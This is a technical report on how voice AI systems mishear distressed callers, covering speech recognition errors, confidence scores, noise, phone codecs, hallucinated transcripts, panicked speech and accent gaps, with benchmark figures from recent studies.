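# How voice AI should act when it cannot understand a distressed caller

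## How a voice system turns a phone call into an action

A voice system is software that holds or follows a telephone conversation and acts on it. It may answer a question, fill in an incident record or put the caller through to someone. Older systems asked callers to press a key or say one word from a short list. Current ones accept ordinary speech because a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) can interpret sentences that designers didn't list in advance. In March 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that such systems were taking calls on emergency centres' administrative lines, including up to 40% of those calls at one centre in Colorado.

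In this report, a distressed caller is someone with an urgent problem whose speech a machine is likely to get wrong. Panic, drink, injury, breathlessness, whispering and background sirens can all cause such errors. The term also covers callers in trouble whose accents the software recognises poorly, although an accent isn't itself distress. How upset a caller sounds is a poor guide to how urgent the problem is. Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025), in *TRIDENT*, a design for handling emergency calls in Caribbean English, point out that trained responders and composed bystanders may report a life-threatening event without any stress in the voice.

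Distressed callers don't all dial an emergency number. Someone may doubt that a pain is serious enough, or may call the number on a hospital letter. Some non-emergency lines are also meant for people in trouble. The sample agent in OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) takes insurance claims from people who have just had an accident, and its instructions cover what to do when a caller becomes upset.

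### One call, step by step

Suppose a caller rings a health line and says "my husband isn't breathing". The phone's microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, which the telephone network compresses, often in a format named G.711. The health line receives a narrower band of sound than the microphone picked up, and anything the connection dropped is missing.

Software must then work out which sounds are speech and when the caller has finished. Engineers call this voice activity detection, and the simple kind relies on loudness. In OpenAI's interface for building voice agents, the default threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 500 milliseconds of silence ends the caller's turn. That suits someone reading out a booking reference, but a caller gasping for breath may pause longer in mid-sentence, and the system will then reply before the caller has finished. Raising the threshold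 can help in noisy places, but the caller must then speak louder to be detected, which is a problem for someone who is hiding. OpenAI also offers a detector that estimates from what the caller has said whether they have finished. It waits longer after a trailing "uhhm", up to eight seconds on its slowest setting.

Next, speech recognition software turns the recorded speech into text. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that modern recognisers use a single model to map sound directly onto word sequences, and output the most probable sequence given both the sound and the patterns in the training data. When the sound is weak, the recogniser fills the gap with words that are likely in ordinary English, which helps explain why so many errors read well.

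The language model receives the transcript along with its standing instructions and the conversation so far. It produces a reply, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud, and may also send a command to other software, such as to open an incident, look up an address or transfer the call. Engineers usually call this chain of recogniser, language model and synthesiser a cascade, and *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes it as typical of earlier production systems.

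*Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), calls the point where a revisable interpretation of what someone said becomes a stored record, a plan or a request that other software can execute the "commitment boundary". The system can easily drop a wrong guess before this point, but afterwards something or someone has to undo the consequences. The boundary need not fall where the caller stops talking, because a pause doesn't show whether there is enough evidence to act on. In OpenAI's interface, a caller who shouts "no, wait" cuts off the spoken reply by default, but cancelling a command already in preparation takes a separate decision.

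### Models with no transcript in the middle

Newer speech-to-speech models, such as GPT-Realtime-2 (OpenAI, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026), take in audio and produce audio directly. They can respond faster, and they can keep information that a transcript loses, such as tone, hesitation, two people talking at once, or whether a caller is laughing or sobbing when they say "I'm fine."

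It's hard to tell how far the new design has replaced the old one. In March 2026, *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* described the chain as the architecture of all production voice agents. That was probably too sweeping, because OpenAI was already selling access to speech-to-speech models.

A model that takes in audio may still make no use of the tone of a caller's voice. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared models that accept speech with chains built around the same language model. One speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost identically to its matching chain, and probes of its internal workings indicated that it based its decisions on text-like representations. The models retained information about tone of voice but did not use it, and the chains did better in background noise. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently from its chain, so the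 finding isn't universal, and it may not carry over to the newest commercial models. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a model which takes in sound will respond to panic in a voice.

With a chain, an engineer can find the step that failed by comparing the recording with the transcript and the transcript with the command. Xu and colleagues note that when a single model gives a fluent but wrong reply, the error is harder to trace to any particular decision. Vendors do supply transcripts with single models, but as a by-product. OpenAI tells developers that a separate process generates the text, and that they should treat it as guidance to what the caller said rather than a precise record of the model's input. The transcript can also arrive after the reply.

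OpenAI's own examples show that either the transcript or the spoken reply can be wrong while the other is right. In one, the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" but the spoken reply correctly refers to an auto accident. In a more worrying example, a caller gave the sample insurance agent a policy number beginning with X, the agent read back one beginning with EG, and the caller corrected it. The agent thanked the caller for clarifying, repeated the wrong number and moved on to the next question. OpenAI had two transcripts of the correction, one from a separate recogniser and one from a second pass by the voice model itself, and both contained the right number. Someone checking only the transcript of the caller's words would not have found the agent's error.

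### Counting wrong words

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. A person writes out what the speaker actually said, software lines that up with the machine's transcript, and the differences fall into three kinds:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words actually spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

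If the recogniser transcribes "My husband isn't breathing" as "my husband is breathing", it has made one substitution in four words, so the word error rate is 25%, and the sentence now means the opposite. If the caller begins with "um", the sentence has five words, and a transcript that only drops the "um" scores 20%, the same as one that keeps the "um" but turns "isn't" into "is". Some evaluators strip out fillers before scoring, which fixes this case but not the general problem that an error counts the same whether or not it changes the meaning. Harrington and colleagues use the example "I was at home", for which "he was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" all score 25%, though only the second is harmless.

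The evidence suggests that the number of transcription errors is a poor guide to how serious they are, at least in medicine. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians rated how much the errors in each of 298 mistranscribed patient utterances would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Some utterances came from mock consultations and others from real calls in which an AI agent checked on people after cataract surgery. Word error rate tracked the ratings poorly, as did more sophisticated measures of textual similarity. The ratings are somewhat uncertain, since the company that runs the cataract calls led the study and the clinicians initially agreed on only 79% of the labels.

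A test of note-taking software supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added steady background noise to simulated consultations. Word error rate rose by 0.71 percentage points, but the share of notes that a grading model scored as unsafe nearly doubled. In one example, the recogniser dropped the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", so the patient appeared to report a symptom they had just denied.

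### Confidence scores

A recogniser also computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, given the audio and the words it has already chosen. A confidence score boils those probabilities down to one number. The version in Galbraith and colleagues' design takes the logarithm of each probability, averages the logarithms over the whole utterance, and converts the average back to a scale from 0 to 1:

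confidence = exp[ (1/n) × Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words, audio) ]

Here n is the number of words or word pieces in the transcript. The formula averages over them because simply multiplying the probabilities would give long sentences low scores just for being long.

Averaging word probabilities can hide a doubtful word. Suppose the recogniser returns "my husband is breathing" with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97 (invented but plausible figures). The lowest probability is correctly on "is", but the geometric mean is 0.87. If the same doubtful word appeared in a twenty-word sentence whose other words all scored 0.98, the mean would be 0.96. Galbraith and colleagues treat scores below 0.7 as low and flag calls below 0.4 for immediate human review, so both sentences would pass. They chose a whole-utterance score because they reasoned that triage needs an overall judgement of whether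 a transcript is reliable, but they have not yet tested the design on emergency calls. A rule based on the least certain word would be more likely to catch this error, though it would presumably also stop many harmless sentences.

Engineers call a confidence score calibrated if, for example, results scored 0.87 are right 87% of the time, but a system's scores may not be. With speech-to-speech models, OpenAI lets developers request log-probabilities for the caller's transcript, but these come from a separate transcription, so a high score doesn't show that the model talking to the caller has understood them.

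### No interpretation, or the wrong one

Researchers who study spoken dialogue distinguish two outcomes when recognition goes badly. In a non-understanding, the system gets no usable interpretation and can detect that it has none. In a misunderstanding, it gets a wrong interpretation and proceeds as if it were right.

Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes calls to an Italian train timetable service in which the system either failed to interpret the caller or misinterpreted them. Noise garbled one caller's opening words, and the system, unable to interpret them, apologised and asked again. Another caller asked for Roma, but the system recognised "Arona", confirmed it and asked for the point of departure. The caller objected. A third caller said "da Pisa alle otto" (from Pisa at eight), which the system recognised as "Pisa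 Aeroporto" (Pisa Airport). When the system read this back, the caller missed the mistake and answered the next question. It surfaced only when the system repeated the whole journey.

Misunderstandings are the more dangerous kind of error because the system continues without detecting them, leaving the caller to catch the mistake. Someone giving chest compressions can't be expected to do that. The thesis chapter *Miscommunication and error handling* notes that some misunderstandings are never discovered.

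Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, compared the effects of misunderstandings and non-understandings. They asked 46 people to book meeting rooms by phone, then fitted a statistical model to 205 of the calls, relating the frequency of each kind of error to whether the booking succeeded. Misunderstandings counted 2.24 times as heavily against success as non-understandings did. Recognisers have improved enormously since 2005, but the ratio describes the effect of an error once it has happened, so it probably still holds better than the paper's error rates. The figure should not be applied to emergencies such as a cardiac arrest, though, because the study covered only room bookings.

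A system can turn some misunderstandings into non-understandings by rejecting any interpretation with a low confidence score. Bohus and Rudnicky's system did this, and non-understandings rose from about 10% of turns to 17%. About 40% of the rejected turns had been correct, so callers were repeating things the system had already understood correctly.

Modern recognisers may be more likely to supply words for speech that is unintelligible. In recordings of 13 young British men in a quiet room, Harrington and colleagues found 69 stretches of speech that they could not reliably make out themselves. The recogniser supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. When noise garbled the opening words of that call to the Italian train service, the system returned no words, which gave it a signal to react to. Software that returns plausible text for unintelligible sound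 has no such signal unless its designers build one.

When a system detects that it is having trouble understanding a caller, it can respond in three main ways. A clarification request asks the caller to repeat or confirm something, as in "Did you say he is not breathing?" A fallback replaces open speech with a simpler way to continue, such as a yes-or-no question, a key press or a text message. A handoff passes the call to a person, along with whatever the system has learned so far. Bohus and Rudnicky describe a typical rule in which the system apologises and repeats the question after one failure, gives more help after a second, and transfers the caller after a third in a row. The rule counts only non-understandings, so it would never be triggered by a transcript that wrongly reads "my husband is breathing."

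## Laboratory tests of noise and bad telephone lines

A speech recogniser is more likely to transcribe "isn't breathing" as "is breathing" when the audio is poor. Researchers measure this effect by degrading recordings with known wording in a controlled way and counting the errors. The voices mostly come from volunteers or speech synthesisers rather than people in distress, but the method can isolate one kind of damage at a time.

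### What noise and the line do to speech

Noise covers quiet sounds first. Vowels are long and loud, while consonants such as "t" and "f" are short and soft, and so is the "n't" in "isn't". Engineers express the balance as a signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At zero they are equal, and below zero the noise is louder.

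A traditional telephone line also removes sound outside a range of about 300 to 3,400 hertz, as Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) note in *TeleASR-Amharic*. Much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f" lies above that range, which is why people on the phone say "S for sugar". Codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission, discard further detail. Mobile and internet calls travel in small packets, and losing several in a row can remove a short word such as "not". Clipping happens when a sound, such as a caller's shout, is too loud for the equipment, which flattens the peaks of the wave and adds harsh overtones.

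Reverberation is the caller's voice bouncing off the walls, so each sound overlaps the next. Line echo is the system's voice leaking from the caller's loudspeaker back into the microphone, and the recogniser may then transcribe the system's question as part of the caller's answer. Echo cancellers reduce the leak, but Xu and colleagues point out that errors at this stage can change the course of a call before recognition begins.

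*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, March 2026) tested seven widely used recognisers, some commercial and some open, on several of these problems. The tests covered reverberation but not line echo. The English word error rates below are averages over the seven.

| Change to the recording | Conversation | Read sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 4.1% |
| G.711 codec (landlines and internet calls) | 20.5% | 10.4% |
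| GSM codec (older mobile phones) | 22.9% | 5.2% |
| Reverberation | 31.9% | 9.5% |
| Clipping | 30.6% | 15.6% |
| Short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 87.6% | 6.7% |

Clipping did more harm than either codec. The codec figures look odd because GSM did less damage to read sentences than G.711, even though it compresses speech far more heavily. One or two systems with very bad results may be distorting the averages. The figures also don't carry over to other languages. In Korean conversation, GSM raised the character error rate from 19.5% to 47.6%.

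### Codecs and lost packets

Accuracy on clean speech is a poor guide to accuracy on a phone line, so a buyer who compares models only on clean speech can choose the wrong one. Marilign and colleagues recorded eight speakers of Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, reading customer-service dialogues in a studio, then passed the recordings through simulated phone lines. Ethio-ASR-Amharic, a 2026 model, had a word error rate of 40.6% on the studio recordings, 49.3% on a simulated 4G call and 79.4% on a simulated 2G call with lost packets. OmniASR-LLM-7B, a 2025 model, had a lower error rate on the studio recordings, 31.6%, but a higher one on the simulated 4G call, 84.3%.

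The 2G simulation combined packet loss with an even narrower frequency range, distortion, hum and heavy noise, so its figure doesn't show the effect of packet loss alone. *Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication* (2025) varied the packet loss rate, and errors rose steadily with it for every compression method tested.

Training on bad lines helps up to a point. When Marilign and colleagues trained a model on much more speech and put a tenth of it through simulated phone lines, the error rate on the 2G call fell from 79.4% to 60.7%, which is still far too high to act on. Training may never remove some of the remaining errors. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026), a study of how precisely software can locate words in a recording, found that adding speech compressed with the mobile codec AMR-NB to the training data hardly reduced the timing errors the codec caused, because, according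 to the paper, the codec destroys the information. That test measured timing rather than wrong words, but a recogniser works from the same sound.

People cope better with a damaged signal than the speech recognisers of a few years ago did. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 29 people, two sizes of Whisper (OpenAI's open recogniser) and Google's speech-to-text service transcribed licence plates. A synthetic voice spelled out the plates in the radio alphabet, and the team corrupted the compressed speech with bursts of errors. In the mildest condition, the larger Whisper model did not differ significantly from the people, but the people's lead grew as the bursts got longer. The software seems to date from about 2023, so the gap may have narrowed since.

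### The Swiss test with emergency noise

In 2025, Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, tested recognisers against the kinds of noise that ambulance crews work in. A speech synthesiser read 99 invented emergency dialogues in German. The team mixed each with four noises (indoor chatter, road traffic, a crowded public hall such as a railway station, and the inside of an ambulance) at five levels from about +18 to −2 decibels. All 1,980 recordings went through six systems:

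- recapp, a commercial Swiss service that the team accessed in March 2025
- three sizes of Whisper v3
- Vosk DE 0.21, an open model that can run offline
- RescueSpeech, an older Whisper model that its developers had trained further on rescue dialogues

Word error rate rose slowly until the noise was nearly as loud as the speech, then sharply. Compared with +18 decibels, it was on average 0.4 percentage points higher at +13, 1.8 at +8, 6.2 at +3 and 19.6 at −2. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on mock English consultations with hospital noise. Its absolute error rate was 6.5% at 50 decibels and 8.8% at 10, on a measure that ignores differences such as "5mg" and "five milligrams". Moderate noise therefore seems to reduce a modern recogniser's accuracy fairly little.

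In the Swiss test, the crowded hall raised word error rate the most, by 7.9 points compared with traffic. The ambulance added 1.9 points and indoor chatter 0.7. Moser and colleagues also measured the error rate on medical terms separately. The crowded hall added 6.7 points to that rate, with mistakes such as "intranasal" for "intravenous", and noise at −2 decibels added 16.7.

That count covered diagnoses, procedures and drugs, because the team had in mind software that fills in crews' paperwork. It left out phrases that a caller is likely to say, such as "no pulse" and "short of breath". The team also found it reassuring that a measure of overall meaning fell only slightly at −2 decibels. That doesn't seem very reassuring, since the measure compares whole dialogues, and losing one "not" would barely change the score.

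Special training didn't guarantee a good result. RescueSpeech's word error rate was 51.8 points higher than that of recapp, the best system, while the general-purpose Whisper v3 Turbo's was 2.6 points higher. RescueSpeech's developers had little more than an hour of clean rescue speech to train it on. recapp also derives from Whisper, but its developers trained it on several thousand hours of Swiss German and standard German.

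Background talk caused far more errors in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) than in the Swiss test, which found it nearly harmless. The paper tested eleven live transcription systems between 1 October and 5 November 2026. One test used audiobook sentences that other researchers had played in a room and recorded with a distant microphone. Error rates were 2.1% to 4.6% on the clean originals, 10.3% to 50.4% with a television on, and 38.7% to 94.9% with several people talking in the room, where most of the errors were missing words. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips with background talk. The most likely reason for the difference from the Swiss test is that a distant speaker's voice is faint at the microphone compared with the talk around them.

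Crowd noise seems to make a recogniser miss words, but when one person speaks clearly near the phone, it can transcribe that person's words as the caller's. *The Voice on the Line* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Parakeet, a recogniser from 2025, had an error rate of 23.2% on 265 real recordings with a second voice, and nearly all the errors were the other person's words.

### Short messages, numbers and radio

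Speech recognition software has its highest error rates on short messages. For *Utilizing Emergency Management Audio Messages for Traffic Incident Management Performance Measures*, Gartner, Vajpayee and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 100,000 public safety radio transmissions in Indiana in May and June 2025, and transcribed 2,907 of them by hand to check the software. Whisper Turbo's average word error rate was 71.7% over all messages, 39.9% over those longer than ten words and 33.2% over those longer than twenty. Google's service also had lower error rates on longer messages. Part of the difference arises because a single mistake in a one-word message is a 100% error rate. But a short message also gives the software less context, and a caller's answer may be a single word, such as "yes", "no" or "upstairs".

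The team also looked at Whisper's confidence scores. Among short messages, routine phrases such as "10-4" scored high, while static and unintelligible fragments scored low. Gartner and colleagues concluded that discarding short, low-scoring messages was a good way to filter out noise. That is probably true for spotting motorway crashes, but on an emergency line the same filter could discard a faint "help".

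Confidence scores also varied by site, with a median of 46% in Gary and 52% in Indianapolis. The report warns that a cut-off suited to one site could discard valid speech at another. The analysis compared confidence with message length and location, not with accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated.

Recognisers also have trouble with numbers and names, so an address is one of the hardest things for a caller to get across on a bad line. In *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) found that recognisers without special training most often confused digits and code words on Chicago police radio. Whisper large-v3, a 2023 model, had a word error rate of about 51%, though the audio was so poor that human transcribers' versions typically differed from one another by 26% to 29%. Marilign and colleagues found that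 recognisers handled numbers inconsistently on real Ethiopian customer calls. In the autumn 2026 tests by Mansoor and colleagues, every system got names right less often than other words, but only Deepgram's gap, 9.7 points, was statistically clear.

### Hallucinated text

Hallucinated text is fluent wording that appears in a transcript although nobody said it. It is the extreme case of a recogniser filling gaps in weak sound with likely words. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, one OpenAI service mostly wrote "you" and "Thank you for watching" for clips with no speech. OpenAI trained its Whisper models on audio from the web, where many videos presumably end with the second phrase.

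Speech that stops abruptly can have the same effect. Tay and colleagues explain that recognisers learn mostly from complete sentences, so a model may add words to a sentence the speaker left unfinished. In their example, the command "delete" becomes "delete all". A voice system can cause this error itself if it treats a gasping caller's pause as the end of their speech.

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues linked hallucinated text to long stretches without speech. Tay and colleagues built on that by adding three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, to recordings. The average error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% in English conversation, and reached about 139% in Japanese conversation and 141% in Korean. An error rate can exceed 100% only if a system adds words, so at least some of the seven systems tested must have written many words that nobody said. Sentences read aloud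 were much less affected, which suggests that a test using only read speech would miss most of the problem.

How often speech recognition writes text for silence or noise depends heavily on the system and its settings. In autumn 2026, Mansoor and colleagues played ten clips of silence or background noise to several versions of Whisper. OpenAI's Whisper-1 service wrote text for all ten. A copy of Whisper Large V3 run by the team wrote a stray "so" or full stop for six, and OpenAI's newer streaming version wrote nothing. Ten clips are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the problem still occurred in some versions.

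A stray "so" is harmless, but stock phrases that replace real speech are more worrying. On two short Spanish clips, the team's own copy of Whisper dropped everything the speaker said and wrote something like "Muchas gracias." An emergency system that received only "thank you" might reasonably treat the caller as fine.

### Cleaning up the sound

Removing noise from audio before speech recognition can increase errors. Chondhekar and colleagues put 500 mock consultations through a widely used noise remover, MetricGAN+, and gave the original and cleaned audio to four recognisers: Whisper large-v3, Parakeet, Gemini Flash 2.0 and their own company's model. The cleaned audio produced more errors in all 40 comparisons, including those with no added noise. With hospital noise at 10 decibels, cleaning raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. MetricGAN+ is designed to make speech sound better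 to people, and in doing so it probably removes faint detail that a recogniser can use.

Other noise removers do better. *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (2026) describes one that blends some of the original sound back into the cleaned version. It lowered errors for three sizes of Whisper, including on real noisy recordings, and the blend worked better than the cleaned sound alone. *SEE* (2026) found that in newer models that take in audio directly, many conventional noise removers failed to reduce the interference inside the model, and some increased it.

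Ordinary noise removers keep bystanders' voices because those are speech, while voice isolators try to keep only the caller's. On the recordings where Parakeet had an error rate of 23.2%, Zolkepli found that VoxLock, an open isolator, reduced it to about 5%. But isolators can also damage the speech of callers who are alone. An early version of Zolkepli's own isolator removed 23% of the caller's speech in the first three seconds, when many people say what is wrong. Further training reduced this loss, but the final version could still cut several seconds of speech when a caller resumed after a silence.

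Emergencies raise a further problem that Zolkepli's call-centre tests weren't designed to examine. The isolator uses the loudest three seconds of audio it has received so far to identify which voice to keep. In a panicked household, the loudest person may not be the one holding the phone. Even if the isolator keeps the caller's voice, it may remove that of the patient, or of a neighbour who knows the address.

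Silence detection can stop a speech recogniser from inventing words, but it can also remove whispered speech. The detector drops audio that it classes as silence before the recogniser can transcribe it. When Mansoor and colleagues put a common detector, Silero, in front of their copy of Whisper, Whisper stopped writing text on the silent clips. But the error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, mostly because whole words were missing. Those whispers came from one speaker, but the effect also appeared in recordings of 107 people, where the rate rose from 11.5% to 38.3%. Making Silero more sensitive reduced the single speaker's rate only to 41.1%. Another detector, TEN, kept nearly all the whispered words, but Whisper still wrote text on two of the ten silent clips.

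Buyers of a hosted service may not be able to see or change this step. In the first test, Zoom's and AssemblyAI's systems left out 26% to 28% of the whispered words, while OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe left out about 1%. On ordinary speech, OpenAI's system had nearly the same accuracy as Zoom's. For a caller who is hiding from someone, this difference in whispered speech could matter more than any other result here. Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software, but they have released their code, recordings and transcripts.

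### Why added noise isn't real noise

Almost all of these tests add noise to speech recorded in quiet or generated by a computer, so they miss how people talk in real noise. People raise their voices, usually with a higher pitch and longer vowels, which phoneticians call the Lombard effect. They also repeat themselves, and may mishear the system's question and answer a different one. Replaying audiobooks in a noisy room has the same problem, because the reader couldn't hear the noise.

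Added-noise tests may exaggerate the harm from noise, because a louder voice improves the signal-to-noise ratio. They may also understate it, because a raised voice is less like the speech that recognisers were trained on and may clip. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic voices lack natural rhythm and hesitation, and that distress, pain or impaired speech could push real error rates higher. Added-noise tests are best for comparing systems under identical conditions and ruling out those that already fail, but they can't be used to predict the error rate for someone shouting over a smoke alarm.

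## Laboratory tests of panic, accent and intoxication

Fear, accent and alcohol change how a caller produces speech, so a quieter room or a better phone won't fix the problem. The evidence is uneven because accent and intoxication are easier to study than panic. Researchers can record people with different accents and give volunteers wine, but they can't ethically make a volunteer believe that their child is dying, so most of what they know about panicked speech comes from actors.

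### What fear does to a voice

Fear prepares the body for effort, so breathing becomes faster and shallower and muscles tighten, including those in the larynx. Tighter vocal folds vibrate faster, which raises the pitch, and pushing air out harder makes the voice louder. Many frightened people talk faster but get fewer words out per breath, so they may pause for breath mid-sentence. The vocal folds may also vibrate less regularly, which listeners hear as a tremble or a rasp.

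Higher pitch is the most consistent of these signs. Galbraith and colleagues cite a review in which 15 of 19 studies found a significant rise in average pitch under stress. They also cite an analysis of real emergencies, including cockpit recordings and 911 calls, in which pitch rose from about 124 to 200 hertz, roughly the difference between a typical man's speaking voice and a typical woman's. Four of the 19 studies didn't report a significant rise, so a steady pitch doesn't show that a caller is calm.

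Pitch alone probably doesn't cause the recognition errors, since recognisers already work for both men and women. Shouting is a bigger problem because people open their mouths wider when they shout, which shifts the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. They also put most of the extra energy into the vowels, so soft sounds such as the "n't" in "isn't" become even weaker by comparison.

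### Actors shouting nonsense

The fullest test of emotional and shouted speech on phones is BERSt, a set of recordings that Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues describe in *BERSting at the Screams* (2025). Ninety-eight professional actors recorded themselves at home with a smartphone app. Each time, the app gave the actor one of 14 nonsense phrases, such as "zebra cats walking on lamps", one of seven emotions and one of 19 positions for the phone. The actor then spoke the phrase, shouted it and screamed it. The positions ranged from beside the face to behind a wall, sometimes with the phone in a bag or a hand over the microphone.

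The phrases were the same for every emotion, so differences in error rate should come from the voice rather than the wording. The final dataset has 4,526 clips, a little under four hours of speech. Listeners in a pilot had trouble telling three levels of loudness apart, so the team labelled clips only as shouted or not shouted. The team deleted clips in which the phone picked up no discernible speech, which makes the results for distant phones look better than they would be in use.

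The best of the five recognisers tested was Whisper turbo, with a word error rate of 29.6% over all the clips. Its results broke down like this:

| Clips | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.3% |
| Disgust | 23.3% |
| Anger | 26.0% |
| Joy | 30.2% |
| Surprise | 32.9% |
| Fear | 34.1% |
| Sadness | 39.1% |
| Not shouted | 23.3% |
| Shouted | 37.4% |
| Phone near the body | 22.4% |
| One to two metres away | 26.8% |
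| Other side of the room | 32.1% |
| Another room | 45.3% |

Each row averages over all the other conditions, so the figure for fear combines spoken and shouted clips at every distance. Distance hurt recognition the most, which matters for a caller who has put the phone on the floor to give chest compressions.

Whisper made the most errors on sad speech, followed by fearful speech. The people who cleaned the data noticed that many actors had played sadness as loud sobbing, which may explain the errors, although three other recognisers didn't do especially badly on sad speech. Shouting added 14 points to Whisper turbo's error rate and 33 points to the error rates of two recognisers trained on far less speech, so a large and varied training set seems to give some protection.

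The error rates in the table are probably higher than they would be on ordinary calls. Even neutral, unshouted speech recorded near the body had an error rate of 17.9%, because a recogniser can't use context to identify the words in a nonsense phrase like "ripped ocean jumper". "He's not breathing" is much more predictable. Surnames and street names are also hard to predict from context, so the nonsense phrases may be a fair test for that part of a call.

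The differences between rows are more useful, but they come from acted speech. Nobody has yet checked that listeners hear the intended emotions in the clips, and an actor playing fear presumably still controls their breathing. Whisper turbo is also a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better. BERSt supports the claim that shouting and distance seriously harm recognition, but its evidence on fear is weaker.

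In *IEMOCAP*, a well-known collection of acted conversations, however, neutral speech was harder to recognise than angry or sad speech. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) gives word error rates of 22.8% for angry speech, 29.5% for sad, 36.3% for neutral and 38.9% for happy. The likely reason is that short utterances are harder to recognise, and about 60% of the neutral utterances had ten words or fewer, against 45% of the angry ones. So a caller who screams a full sentence may be easier to transcribe than one who flatly answers "no".

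A buyer who tests a system with panicked callers generated by a speech synthesiser may learn only whether it copes with mild agitation. *ASR for Affective Speech* (2026) found that synthetic emotional speech raised error rates, mostly through wrong words, and that the synthesiser with the more variable delivery caused more errors. But much of the speech from two of the synthesisers scored low for emotional intensity.

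### Street names

A caller's accent affects how well a voice AI understands them even before distress makes their speech harder to recognise. It also affects whether the system correctly recognises the information that an emergency service most needs to get right.

For *How Speech Models Miss What Matters Most*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to record themselves saying "I'm on" followed by the name of a San Francisco boulevard. Each person recorded 29 names, including Arguello, Font and Junipero Serra, for a total of 2,262 recordings. All the speakers could speak and read English, and the team listened to the recordings to check that the names were recognisable. The team then transcribed the recordings with 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft, several of them tuned for phone calls. It counted a transcript as correct if the name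 sounded right, so it accepted "Ceasar" for "Cesar".

On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong. Together AI's later blog post, *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), gives 39% for what appear to be the same recordings and the same number of models.

 

Word error rate understated the problem. Whisper Large got 27% of the street names wrong, but its overall word error rate was only 14% because it nearly always transcribed "I'm on" correctly. A one-letter error such as "Bont" for "Font" also looks trivial, but it matters when someone has to drive to the address.

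Telling the models that the speaker was about to give an address made almost no difference, because they guessed more street names but not the right ones. Even when the team gave them the full list of 29 names to choose from, average accuracy reached only 76%, and a real city has thousands of streets.

Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people with a different primary language. These figures match the overall average only if the 46% refers to the ten speakers who didn't list English as a primary language, with the 49 multilingual speakers somewhere in between. With only ten people in that group, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

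To measure how far the transcribed places were from the intended ones, Zhou and colleagues looked up the names transcribed by one small model, Whisper Base, on Google Maps. The average driving distance was 1.26 miles for English-only speakers and 2.4 miles for the others. These averages leave out the 9% of recordings for which Google Maps found no place. Those errors might be safer on an emergency line, because someone would notice that the address didn't exist.

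The paper also offers an inexpensive partial remedy. The team used voice-cloning software to create training speech with varied pronunciations. The software gave every English sentence an American or British accent, so they had it say each street name within a sentence in another language, such as "Estoy en Washington", and then extracted the name. Training on fewer than 1,000 of these clips raised Whisper Base's accuracy by 60% for multilingual speakers and 116% for speakers without English as a primary language, both relative to their starting accuracy. (The abstract gives the second gain as nearly 60%.) A city could do the same, but it would need to use its own street names, because training on others raised overall accuracy only from about 40% to 46%.

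### How large the accent gap is now

Newer recognisers make fewer errors for everyone, but their error rate is still about twice as high for some accents as for others. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) recorded 156 people with 14 accents improvising customer-service calls, and tested 12 open recognisers on 129 hours of speech. The table gives the average word error rate and the most accurate recogniser's rate for nine of the accents.

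| Accent | Average of 12 recognisers | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Southern American | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

With 10 to 16 speakers per accent, a few difficult voices could change an accent's result. But the accents ranked in a similar order across models, and models with good average results didn't always have small gaps between accents. Most speakers recorded in quiet homes, and none were in an emergency.

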